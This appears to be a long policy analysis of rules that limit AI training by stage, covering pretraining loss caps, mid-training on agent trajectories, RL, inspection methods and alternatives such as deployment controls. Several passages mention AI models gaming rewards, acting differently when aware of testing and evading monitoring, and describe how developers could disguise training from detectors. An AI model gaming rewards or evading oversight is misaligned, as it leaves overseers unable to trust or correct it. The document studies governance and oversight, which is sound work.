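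An auditor would notice that, but Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases in which it is unclear whether anyone is gaming the measure. A developer may have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to divide text into tokens in an unusual way. The auditors they have in mind would judge much more than the loss. They would read the training code and data, and might train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the loss had failed to reveal.

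### Which checkpoint is the base model

A training run produces many checkpoints, each with its own loss. Anthropic notes that it measured some of the Claude losses on near-final checkpoints. The loss usually falls as the learning rate approaches zero, so a checkpoint from shortly before the end tends to have a higher loss than the finished base model. This makes little difference to a chart covering more than three years, but it could matter to a limit, because successive models can have very similar losses. Claude Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and Fable 5.1 a loss of 0.248.

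Mid-training makes the choice of checkpoint more important. Suppose loss on held-out code may not fall below 0.70, and a model reaches 0.72 after the main part of pretraining. The developer then lowers the learning rate and adds 100 billion tokens of software projects and agent trajectories, which bring the loss down to 0.69. The developer has complied if the limit applies to the checkpoint before mid-training, but not if it applies to the one after. Current usage supports both readings, since *K2-Horizon* calls its mid-trained flagship a base model, while many definitions put mid-training after pretraining.

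If the rule specified the last checkpoint before RL, the official figure could come from an early copy of the model while the main run continued. Bansal and colleagues, for example, applied RL to copies of a model that had completed less than a tenth of its planned pretraining.

The lowest loss that any checkpoint reaches before release would be a better basis for the limit. It needs no boundary between the stages, and it would include next-token training that a developer had moved into the RL stage. It would still not measure the gains from RL itself. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's post acknowledges that reasoning in writing before answering doesn't lower a model's perplexity, although such reasoning accounts for much of the difference between o3 and GPT-4o.

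### More effort in reinforcement learning

The third drawback Kaplan lists is that a limit on pretraining alone would give companies a reason to apply much more RL to smaller, cheaper base models. Companies might even put ordinary next-token training inside the RL stage.

Anthropic warns in its post, as quoted in The Rupture Brief, that this "may be a more dangerous path". The company has thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in even one environment's reward can teach a model to pursue scores instead of what its developers wanted. Some of Anthropic's recent alignment incidents involved faulty environments. Bengio and colleagues object to RL for a similar reason, so a limit on pretraining loss could encourage the kind of training they most want to avoid.

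Kaplan also offers evidence that better base models are easier to align. Four Claude models received the same post-training, and an automated audit scored their misaligned behaviour (lower is better). 机器之心 reports scores, from the weakest base model to the strongest, of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The order fits the argument, but four models are very few, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason.

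However, OpenAI has evidence that as the loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. It therefore remains unclear whether a stronger base model or more RL is the greater danger, and which stage a regulator should prefer to limit.

Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

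### Whether an incomplete limit is worth having

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would not train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They consider it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could most likely help build more intelligent systems despite the cap.

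Their other main concern is overhang, meaning progress that accumulates unused. Companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, as Lorica also notes, and apply them all at once when it ended or when one company broke it. Someone could also steal the methods and use them sooner. Larsen and colleagues would much prefer a version that also restricted research on pretraining methods.

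They nevertheless support the simple version, provided that a reasonable third party decides whether companies comply. Pachocki does not name such a party in his post. They argue that a temporary delay still provides more time, and that outsiders would probably notice flagrant gaming and could amend the standard. The limit is incomplete because it misses progress made after pretraining, but in their view this is a reason to reject it only if it crowds out better measures. A commenter under Davidmanheim's post is more critical and asks whether OpenAI means to allow all post-training.

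An incomplete limit is easier to justify when it aims to slow progress than when it aims to prevent a particular kind of system. A cap on loss that halved the rate of improvement would achieve a good deal. A ban on agentic fine-tuning would achieve little if developers could build the same agents with mid-training, because they would only have to move the training data to an earlier stage.

A legislature could combine a cap on pretraining loss with a ban on RL, so that each rule blocked the obvious response to the other. A developer might still satisfy both with a separate mid-training run, in which the model learned from millions of agent trajectories, or records of agents at work. The run would involve no RL, and by the scaling formula that Pistillo and Villalobos use, 200 billion tokens of trajectories would lower Qwen3-30B-A3B's loss by less than 0.1 per cent. Loss on held-out code could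 fall further, because software trajectories contain so much code, but a developer with a little room under the cap could probably stay within the limit.

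## What an inspector can check

An inspector looking for a mid-training run on agent trajectories could examine chip use, the declared training recipe, the training data and the saved checkpoints. Chip use would look the same as in any other training run. The inspector could find the trajectories in the training data if they had the real data and a workable definition of a trajectory.

### Patterns of chip use

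Next-token training repeats a short cycle. The chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), work back through it to find how each weight should change (the backward pass), and update the weights. A large run repeats this cycle on thousands of chips for weeks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists steady peak throughput and particular patterns of communication between chips as signs of frontier-scale training.

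RL also needs a supply of new attempts. The model writes them token by token, using only forward passes, and pauses while its tools run. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured agentic RL on 16 chips and found that the attempts took over 70 per cent of the time. *RollPacker* (2025) describes runs in which chip use peaked near 80 per cent at the start of a batch of attempts, then fell to zero on chips that had finished their short answers and were waiting for the longest ones. *RollArt* (2025) lists four kinds of work in agentic RL: generating attempts, training, running the environments and computing rewards.

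| Work | What the chips do | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on any text | Forward pass, backward pass, update | Steady, near peak |
| RL: attempts | Forward passes, with pauses for tools | Uneven, with idle periods |
| RL: updates | Forward pass, backward pass, update | Bursts, if the same chips also make the attempts |
| Serving customers | Forward passes | Follows customer demand |

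An inspector could recognise the alternation between attempts and updates if the same chips did both. But *Libra* (2026) reports that recent systems commonly run the two at the same time on separate clusters, with the attempts coming from a slightly outdated copy of the model. One cluster then shows only training, and the other only inference (the ordinary running of a model). Gao and colleagues even run attempts on chips that are serving customers, because those chips used only about 19 per cent of their computing capacity on average. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) notes that RL attempts and customer services often use the same software, although RL tasks arrive in planned batches and recur in later rounds. The traffic between clusters may be a better clue, since records of the attempts have to travel one way and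 new weights the other.

The detectors researchers have tested recognise training in general and have no separate category for RL. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports telling training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy on nine types of chip, using nine built-in readings that include power, temperature and memory use. When operators tried to disguise the training, accuracy in the hardest cases fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

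In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of a single chip, so they did not have to trust the operator's software. Their detector separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training stood out mainly because of the weight update, which is quieter than the other steps. Each of their five-second training recordings included at least one complete update. A chip that generates RL attempts for minutes between updates would therefore probably look like inference in most recordings.

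Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector on the electrical pattern of the work that the operator had declared, so that it flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recordings of training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, although the test involved one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters. The detector needs no examples of forbidden work, which is an advantage when nobody has collected examples of RL. But it needs an accurate recording of the permitted work, and with a faulty one it can miss training without raising any alarm.

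None of these methods would identify training on stored trajectories, because the chips perform the same operations on a trajectory as on any other text of the same length. Long trajectories require long inputs, which change the pattern of computation, but developers also use long inputs to train on books and software projects. Running an agent to produce the trajectories is inference. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would begin its chip monitoring by distinguishing inference from training, and would therefore classify producing trajectories as a permitted activity.

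### The declared recipe

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) observes that training a useful model and training a harmful one require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. He therefore proposes checking chips against a record of the training. Software built into each chip would save a copy of the weights in its memory at random moments, along with a hash of that copy. The developer would keep a transcript containing the training data in order, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the hashes and check that the training described in the transcript produces the matching weights.

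Shavit lists "the fraction of steps trained via reinforcement learning" among the facts that inspectors could establish from a training transcript. Reinforcement learning is easy to recognise in an accurate transcript because the code contains a scoring step and the data consist of the model's own attempts. Next-token training on trajectories uses the same code and much the same settings as other next-token training, so an inspector could identify it only from the data.

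The method also works much better for large runs. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, with 90 per cent probability and within 30 days of its end, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year if there were 10 million chips, which about 232 inspectors could do. The 300-billion-token agentic run on Qwen3-30B-A3B takes 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1,700 times less. By Shavit's formula, finding it would take about 390 million inspections a year, or 39 for every chip. A separate agentic run by a company that had downloaded the weights would almost certainly go unnoticed. But if the original developer mixed the same trajectories into a large pretraining run, the inspectors would receive them as part of the transcript.

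### Proof that the data are the real data

A training transcript is useful to an inspector only if it is true. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces the "Proof-of-Training-Data" problem, in which a developer has to convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The verifier could confirm this by repeating the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original.

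Their cheaper test relies on a model's tendency to predict text unusually well just after training on it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

If the developer used d between two checkpoints, M should jump at the second one and then fade. In experiments with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, average memorisation of each stretch of data was highest at the checkpoint right after it. Testing 1 per cent of the data added about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training. Choi and colleagues also derive the starting weights and the order of the documents from the dataset, so changing a single document would produce a completely different order.

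The memorisation test checks documents that the developer has declared. It can't find undeclared documents, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Repeating a stretch of training can expose undeclared data, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that modest additions may go undetected. Their protocol doesn't apply to RL, since the data do not exist until the model generates them. Shavit's fraction of RL steps therefore still had no tested method of proof a few months later, when Shavit co-wrote this paper with Choi.

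Liu and Sharma (2026) argue in *Training Witnesses* that a memorisation test cannot reliably detect added data, and they built software as an alternative. For each training update, it records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state (the running averages that guide the next update) and the data. It signs these records and links them in a chain, so that changing a record later would break the chain. It also repeats a random sample of updates to check that they produce the recorded weights. A verifier can then ask whether the developer used a particular text, or ask for proof that it did not.

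Liu and Sharma repeated 1 per cent of updates. If that were the only safeguard, the chance of missing all k false updates would be 0.99ᵏ, or about 5 per cent for 300 updates. An undeclared run of 200 billion tokens, with 4 million tokens per update, would involve 50,000 updates and would almost certainly be detected. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19 per cent longer. The method is a large advance on 2023, but frontier models are far bigger, and the practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with the recording program. An inspector of agentic training also wants to know whether the data include any trajectories, which is a broader question than whether they include a particular text.

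To answer broader questions, cryptographers are working on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving a whole training run is much harder than proving a single answer, because training is long, often random and far more complex. Narrower proofs are more practical. In ZkAudit, a system that the survey describes, the developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, so that any later change to them would show. Auditors can then request the result of any function computed over them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that fine-tuning stayed within declared data quotas. Either method could enforce a limit on trajectories once someone has written a function that recognises them.

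### The EU's public summary

The public summary of training data that the EU requires for general-purpose models covers every stage of training. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), a law firm's account, lists what the official template asks for:

- For public datasets, developers name the large ones, meaning those that make up more than 3 per cent of the public data of the same type, and describe the rest in general terms.
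- They need to give only limited information about private datasets obtained from others.
- For data collected from the web, they describe their crawlers and list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content. Small companies list 5 per cent or 1,000 domains.
- They state whether they used customers' data, and which kinds of product collected it.
- They report synthetic data that they created for training, particularly by distillation.

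Because the summary covers all stages, moving a dataset from fine-tuning to mid-training does not take it out of the summary. But nothing in this list requires a developer to report how many agent trajectories it used, or when. A developer that uses 10 trillion tokens of public text datasets has to name only those larger than 300 billion tokens, so it would not have to name the open tool-use corpus that Jiang and colleagues built, which has about 20 billion. Trajectories from the developer's own agent would come under synthetic data, where a reader might learn that distillation took place but not that it taught the model to act.

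The template mainly serves copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work, and it protects trade secrets by requiring less detail about some sources. An inspector can use it as a list of places to start looking.

### Finding trajectories in a sample

With access to the real data, finding trajectories takes little reading unless they are very rare. If a share q of the documents are trajectories, a random sample of n documents contains at least one with probability

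1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 0.5 per cent of the documents are trajectories, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99.3 per cent chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one. If only 0.01 per cent are trajectories, the inspector needs to sample about 30,000 documents for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

Measuring the share of trajectories in a corpus takes a larger sample than detecting that there are any. An inspector who finds 5 trajectories among 1,000 documents can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that they make up between about 0.2 and 1.2 per cent of the corpus's documents. Because trajectories are long, this figure can also understate their share of the text. If an ordinary document has 1,000 tokens and a trajectory has 30,000, then 0.5 per cent of the documents contain 13 per cent of the tokens. An inspector would find such trajectories much sooner by picking tokens at random and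 reading the documents that contain them.

Sampling each stretch of the run separately would show when the trajectories entered, whatever the developer called that stage.

Software could do much of the reading. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that trusted AI models could search large amounts of data for violations, and gives surveillance video from data centres as its example. With training text, false alarms are a problem. If 100 documents in a million are trajectories, and a classifier finds all 100 but also flags 1 per cent of the others, people would have to read about 10,100 documents to confirm the 100.

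A more serious problem is deciding what to confirm. The sample might contain a log of an agent repairing a calendar program, with real test results, which everyone would count as agent training data. It might also contain a model-written plan ending in a search query nobody ran, a programmer's bug report with the discussion and eventual fix, and a web page on how to claim hospital expenses. Developers have also trained agents on plans and bug reports like these, and have turned such web pages into agent trajectories.

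If explicit procedures are as common as Xu and colleagues found, a sample of 1,000 documents with 5 clear trajectories would also contain about 140 procedures. An inspector who counts only trajectories could report a share of 0.5 per cent, while one who also counts procedures could report more than 14 per cent, even if they agree on what every document contains. A larger sample would make both figures more precise but would not bring them closer together.

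Legislators could settle many cases with a definition that requires certain features, such as a stated goal, at least two tool calls and the result of each. Inspectors could apply that definition consistently, but it would leave out unexecuted plans and exercises without tool calls, which also help teach agents.

### Testing the saved checkpoints

Checkpoints offer a way round the question of definition, since an inspector can measure what the model has learned without classifying the documents that taught it. The developers of *IQuest-Q1* track pretraining and mid-training with a measure called bits-per-byte on held-out agent trajectories, meaning records of competent agents that they keep out of the training data:

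BPB = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum is the model's total prediction error on the trajectory, in bits, and B is the trajectory's length in bytes (about one per character in English). A lower figure means the model predicts the agent's behaviour better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the figure comparable between models that split text differently.

The model doesn't have to act, so the inspector needs no tools or test environments. This makes it practical to score every saved checkpoint. Here is an invented example:

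| Tokens so far | BPB on web text | BPB on human-written code | BPB on agent trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 11 trillion | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 12 trillion | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Between 11 and 12 trillion tokens, the model became much better at predicting agent trajectories and hardly better at anything else. The inspector would then sample documents from that stretch instead of the whole corpus. The code column matters because many trajectories are mostly code, so a larger share of ordinary code could also lower the trajectory score. A sudden improvement like this is realistic, because Qin and colleagues ran checkpoints as agents and found that they improved sharply over the stage that introduced trajectories.

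A developer might be able to prove such scores without handing over the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden model achieves a claimed score on given texts. The method can also compare two checkpoints. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that an auditor can choose the test inputs for such a proof, and that the computation required doesn't grow with the number of training steps. An auditor could therefore supply secret trajectories after the developer had committed to its checkpoints.

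The weights may contain signs of RL. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of them stayed exactly the same from one RL update to the next, which fits the contrast with mid-training that Runwal and colleagues observed. Next-token training at a very low learning rate might leave a similar pattern, so comparing weights before and after an update could help an inspector decide where to look but could not prove a violation.

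Bits-per-byte has limits as evidence for a regulator. IQuest Research built it to guide its own training, and a legal limit would give developers an incentive to report a worse figure, as Kaplan described for pretraining loss. The score also depends on which trajectories are used. A model may score well because it can predict the format of one company's logs, or tool output, which often makes up more of the text than the agent's own words. An inspector could reduce both problems by using trajectories from several agents and counting only the tokens the agents wrote.

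A model can also predict an agent's steps well but act poorly. During the test, it always sees the recorded agent's earlier steps, which were mostly right, but when it acts, it has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose a task has 200 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time finishes about 2 per cent of such tasks, and one that chooses correctly 99.5 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent. The two could have very similar bits-per-byte. Real agents can recover from some errors, which makes it even harder to calculate how prediction relates to success. IQuest Research therefore also divides long tasks into separate abilities and tests how reliably the model performs each one.

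The measure is least informative after RL, because RL rewards any route to a solution. A model may become a better agent while getting worse at predicting another agent's habits. A checkpoint from before RL can also have benefits that appear only after fine-tuning, as Akter and colleagues found. To detect that kind of preparation, an inspector would have to fine-tune the checkpoints before comparing them.

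## Rules that do not depend on the stage

An inspector can sample documents and test checkpoints without knowing which stage of training they belong to. Legislators could also write rules that don't mention stages. They could limit agentic data wherever developers use it, require tests of what a model can do at set checkpoints, have regulators judge rearranged training by its substance, or restrict what a finished model may do with tools.

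Cases A to D are a good test of these rules because different definitions put them in different stages. The cases were instructions mixed into pretraining (A), Alibaba's 300-billion-token agentic run (B), RL on mathematics before any fine-tuning (C) and Cursor's further training of Moonshot's model (D). A rule aimed at agents should cover B and D but not A or C.

### A limit on agentic data

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes two ways to regulate data. A law could use data as a trigger, so that anyone who trains on more than a certain amount, or on a sensitive kind, has to report it and submit the model for evaluation. Alternatively, a government or private body could hold the sensitive data and let only vetted researchers use it. Controlled access suits data that few people have, such as some biological data. It suits agent trajectories badly, because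 anyone with a capable open model and some software tasks can produce more of them. That leaves a trigger or an outright limit. A limit might read:

> No developer may train a model, at any stage, on more than N tokens of agent records. An agent record states a goal and contains two or more actions addressed to software, each followed by its result. Records that the model produces during its own training count toward the limit.

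The last sentence covers agentic RL without defining it, because a model's attempts at agent tasks are agent records. Cursor's RL on coding tasks would count, but the RL on mathematics in case C would not.

But the definition also covers a lot of ordinary text that nobody wrote to train an agent. Programmers who ask for help on a forum often paste in a terminal log, with the commands they typed and what the computer printed. A tutorial on setting up a web server alternates between commands and their expected output. In an issue thread, where users report faults in a program, a maintainer may ask for one command after another while the user posts the results.

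If such pages supplied one token in a thousand, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain 15 billion tokens of "agent records". The trajectories that raised NVIDIA's score on real software bugs by 3 points totaled about 10 billion tokens. On these figures, any N low enough to prohibit NVIDIA's run would also prohibit ordinary pretraining.

Drafters could add that a language model must have written at least part of the record. That would exclude most terminal logs and older tutorials, and it fits NVIDIA's finding that records of human work did little for its models. The narrower wording still fails in three places:

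- Coding agents now post fixes and test results to public software projects, so a recent web crawl contains agent records that the developer never looked for. The law would need to ask what the developer knew.
- Much of Alibaba's data in case B consists of a plan and a single tool call that nobody executed. Such text produced much of the run's benefit, yet it contains only one action and no result. If the law dropped those requirements, it would cover any model-written guide that includes a command.
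- Developers cut long documents to fit the model's input. A trajectory of 30,000 tokens becomes four pieces at 8,000 tokens each, and only the first may state the goal. The limit therefore has to apply to the record as the developer obtained it.

These errors are serious if the rule bans training runs above N, but tolerable if exceeding N only triggers further requirements. A developer who exceeded N by accident would then have to file a report and have the model tested, which costs far less than abandoning a training run. Caputo doubts that data will become the main bottleneck on AI progress, because models can generate so much of it, and agentic data supports this view.

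### Capability tests at set checkpoints

A rule about capabilities does not have to define a trajectory. It could require a developer to stop and notify officials once a checkpoint completes more than, say, 40 per cent of a secret set of long tasks. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission decide that a model has "high-impact capabilities" whatever its training compute. But Caputo expects officials to rely mainly on the compute threshold, because they cannot evaluate every model and need some way to choose which ones to examine.

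A test result depends on how well the testers bring out what the model can do. Bringing this out is especially hard with base models. Qin and colleagues found that a change in the layout of the log could make a capable base model look almost incapable. A developer who wants to stay under the limit has no reason to search for the better layout.

Testers could fine-tune each checkpoint before testing it. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuning on 33 billion tokens takes about 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.1 per cent of the compute for pretraining. However, fine-tuning on trajectories also teaches the model new skills. After NVIDIA's long fine-tuning, even the base model that had seen no trajectories in mid-training solved well over half of the software bugs. A limit of 50 per cent would reject both that model and the mid-trained copy, though both might pass if tested without fine-tuning.

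The law therefore has to specify how much elicitation testers must do. A reasonable standard is as much as someone with access to the model could realistically do. That includes substantial fine-tuning if the model's weights are published, but it may include little more than good prompts and ordinary agent software if customers can reach the model only through the developer's service.

A test also comes after the training it is meant to govern. If officials tested Qwen3-30B-A3B after every 1 per cent of its pretraining, the model would train on 360 billion tokens between tests. Alibaba's entire agentic run would fit into one such interval, and nearly half of the measured gain in that run came from the first 15 billion tokens. Officials could require a test whenever the data change, but they would then have to define how large a change counts, which is the same problem as defining where a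 stage begins. It would be simpler to measure how well every saved checkpoint predicts agent trajectories and run the full test when that ability suddenly improves.

Even a well-timed test can detect the capability only after a model has it. Officials can still forbid the model's release, which may be enough if they are worried about products but is less reassuring if they are worried about theft or an agent that the developer uses internally.

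Capability tests also need a regulator with its own expertise. Caputo points out that many existing evaluations measure what a model can do without establishing how that ability would lead to harm. Caputo also suggests offering companies free or subsidised automated evaluations if many more of them reach the frontier. Companies could use the resulting safety accreditation to attract customers or lower their insurance costs.

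### A purpose clause, and what tax law suggests

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who rearrange a transaction to fit a favourable definition. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Gregory owned all of a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company on 18 September 1928. Three days later the old company transferred the shares to the new one, and on 24 September the new company dissolved and passed them to her. She sold them at once and reported the profit as a capital gain, which was taxed much less.

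The law gave favourable treatment to a "reorganization", which it defined as a transfer of assets between companies under the same control. Gregory's transfer met every part of that definition. The Supreme Court still ruled against her, because the new company had no business and existed only to pass on the shares. The judges accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and set her motive aside, but concluded that what she had done was not "the thing which the statute intended".

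This approach is called substance over form. A purpose clause in an AI law could apply it by treating any training as agentic fine-tuning if it gave the model substantially the same abilities, no matter when the training took place. The law would have to state its aim, because judges would need to know which abilities the legislature wanted to prevent. Detailed definitions of each stage could make the judges' task harder. In the earlier appeal, *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), the Second Circuit accepted that the more detailed a statute becomes, the less room judges have to interpret it, although it too ruled against Gregory.

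American courts can also combine several steps into one under the step-transaction doctrine. The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021) describes three tests:

- The end-result test asks whether the parties intended the steps from the outset as parts of a single transaction. It requires proof of an agreement or understanding between them.
- The interdependence test asks whether the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones.
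- The binding-commitment test asks whether the parties were already committed to the later steps when they took the first. Courts seldom use it.

If a law limits fine-tuning on trajectories, a developer could mid-train on a large collection of them and then do a short, permitted round of fine-tuning. To treat the two steps as one under the interdependence test, a regulator would have to show that the mid-training was pointless on its own. But in *daVinci-Dev*, mid-training alone brought the larger model close to the score it reached with both mid-training and fine-tuning. The regulator's argument gets weaker as mid-training becomes a better substitute for fine-tuning.

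The end-result test would rarely connect two companies, because a company that publishes its weights usually has no agreement about what a particular user will train them to do. The Tax Adviser adds that the tax authority generally cannot reorder steps or invent new ones. If a developer spread trajectories through pretraining from the first day, a regulator who called this fine-tuning would be inventing a separate run.

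Congress wrote a related doctrine, economic substance, into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than tax. An AI law modelled on these two conditions would require that moving the data meaningfully changed the training and that the developer had a substantial engineering reason for the move. Alibaba, Meituan and NVIDIA would easily satisfy both. They moved trajectories into earlier training to obtain more data, save money or improve performance, and they had no ban to avoid.

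The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) illustrates what can serve as evidence of intent. In December 2018 the telecommunications company Liberty Global carried out a four-step plan in four days. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper in a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth, the company sold its interest in the subsidiary, treated its $2.4 billion gain as a dividend and deducted all of it. The government did not dispute on appeal that the plan complied with the letter of the tax code, but the court considered the four steps together and refused the deduction.

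Proof was unusually easy to find because Liberty Global had described in its own documents the mismatch in the rules that it meant to exploit, and had admitted that the first three steps had no substantial purpose apart from tax. An AI developer is more likely to have internal experiments showing that using the data earlier improved the model. A regulator would need access to those experiments and staff able to judge whether they explain the decision to move the data. The most useful evidence might be a change of plan, if a developer had always used trajectories in fine-tuning and moved them to an earlier stage soon after a rule restricted fine-tuning.

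Judge Eid dissented, arguing that looking to the statute's purpose gave the government "a blank check" to reject transactions it disliked. Three judges repeated the concern about clarity in August, when they dissented from the Tenth Circuit's order refusing a rehearing in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). The objection would be stronger in AI law, because tax judges can draw on nearly a century of cases, while a developer planning a training run would have none.

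Delay is a further problem. The appeals court ruled more than seven years after the transaction. A government can still collect tax at that point, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

Purpose clauses work better as protection for a numerical threshold. Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 5 - 15)*, forbids large online platforms from splitting up their services to stay below the thresholds at which the law applies. The European Commission can demand information from a company it suspects of doing so. A similar clause would suit the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which limits compute per run and doesn't add successive runs together. Officials would only have to show that the runs belonged together, which is a far narrower question than whether mid-training counts as fine-tuning.

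### Rules on deployment

The last alternative is to regulate what a model may do once it is running, instead of how it is trained. Officials could require a person's approval before an agent spends money or changes important software, or limit how many actions it takes between approvals. These rules would also cover a base model that ordinary software turns into an agent by running its output as commands, which restrictions on training can easily miss.

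Some of the necessary technology is already in commercial use. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed 20 mechanisms for governing models while they run, using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. For 15 of them, the underlying technology was in production. Three are particularly relevant to agents:

- Action gates check each proposed action against a written policy.
- Sandboxes are closed environments in which an agent can run code or edit files without affecting other systems. OpenAI offered one ready-made, while the other companies mostly left customers to build their own.
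- Off-switches let a provider slow down, suspend or end a customer's access.

"In production" means that companies sell or use the technology, but a regulator could not yet rely on all of it. Ansari therefore also rated each mechanism against developers, companies that deploy models, users, and people who fine-tune models, each at three levels of resources. Thirteen mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state that deploys models itself, since it can run them on its own computers instead of a commercial platform. These ratings are Ansari's judgement alone. A second person checked only some of Ansari's separate ratings of how close the mechanisms were to practical use.

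Fine-tuning can remove a refusal that a model learned in training, but not an action gate that runs as separate software, unless the person doing the fine-tuning also controls that software. The gate checks the action itself, so it doesn't matter whether the model learned to propose that action in pretraining, mid-training or RL.

Most of these mechanisms do not apply to developers, because they take effect only when somebody runs the model. They also do not help when people run open weights on their own machines, where no provider can check an action or suspend an account. A rule about public products would miss the agents that a developer uses internally.

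Lawmakers could extend the rule to every run in which a model has access to tools. That would restrict agentic RL and the collection of real trajectories, because both involve an agent operating software. Next-token training on stored trajectories would remain legal, but the rule would apply to the resulting model as soon as someone gave it a tool.

Limits on autonomy need careful wording too. A rule that requires approval after every 50 actions is easy to check in a log, but a single command can start a program that makes a thousand changes. Requiring approval for particular effects, such as payments or file deletions, avoids that problem, but someone has to list them in advance.

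Caputo considers counting the compute used in deployment as well as in training. Cloud providers would report customers whose use of a model exceeded its training compute by some margin. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so a customer would have to process three times as many tokens as the model was trained on just to match its training compute. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is 108 trillion tokens, enough for an agent to complete 108 million tasks at a million tokens each. Such reports might reveal an enormous fleet of agents, but not one dangerous agent acting alone. Caputo acknowledges that dangerous uses may not need unusual amounts of compute, and that this monitoring intrudes more on users than watching for large training runs.

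The table applies the four alternatives to cases A to D. It uses the narrower wording of the data rule and the version of the purpose clause that judges training by its effect.

| Rule | A: instructions in pretraining | B: continual run on agentic data | C: RL before fine-tuning | D: second company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on agentic data | Not covered | Covers complete trajectories; misses plans with one unexecuted call | Not covered | Covers the RL, but little of the continued pretraining |
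| Capability test | Well below any likely limit | Probably above the limit, if testers fine-tune first | Well below any likely limit | Probably above the limit |
| Purpose clause | Not covered | Covered, if the regulator can prove the effect | Not covered | Covered, if the regulator can prove the effect |
| Deployment rule | Applies only if the model gets tools | Applies when the agent searches the web | Applies only if the model gets tools | Applies when the agent edits code |

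The capability test and the purpose clause sort the cases correctly, but both depend on measurements made after training. The data rule is the only one of the four that could stop a run before it starts, but it misses much of case B.

### The case for keeping the stage

A rule that names a stage is much easier to apply than any of these. An official can read the developer's training plan and see whether it includes fine-tuning or RL on agent tasks, without needing a secret set of tests, a classifier for trajectories or a court case about intent. Pistillo and Villalobos defend compute thresholds on similar grounds, as a simple though imprecise way to pick out the models that deserve more attention.

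According to Caputo, rules based on large pretraining runs let officials see who is training by tracking chips and energy, and they place the burden on a few large companies instead of on users. Caputo worried that both advantages would fade if pretraining stopped producing better models. The steep fall in loss in 2026 suggests that pretraining has not stalled, although RL and agentic mid-training now add to what it produces. A rule about post-training can't rely on a visible mass of chips, but it can still be limited to large developers.

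Until developers change their methods, such a restriction on post-training would also affect nearly every agent they sell. Alibaba, Meituan, NVIDIA and Cursor all followed their earlier training on code or agentic data with fine-tuning, RL or both. They had good reason to, since base models still perform much worse than their post-trained versions.

Changing methods takes extra training. On one benchmark, NVIDIA's mid-training replaced two thirds of the fine-tuning, but the two together used a third more tokens than fine-tuning alone for about the same result. A large developer would hardly notice the increase, because an agentic run of that size can add less than 1 per cent to the compute used in pretraining. A small company that only fine-tunes other people's models would find it much harder. The rule may therefore restrain small companies more than the large ones its supporters worry about.

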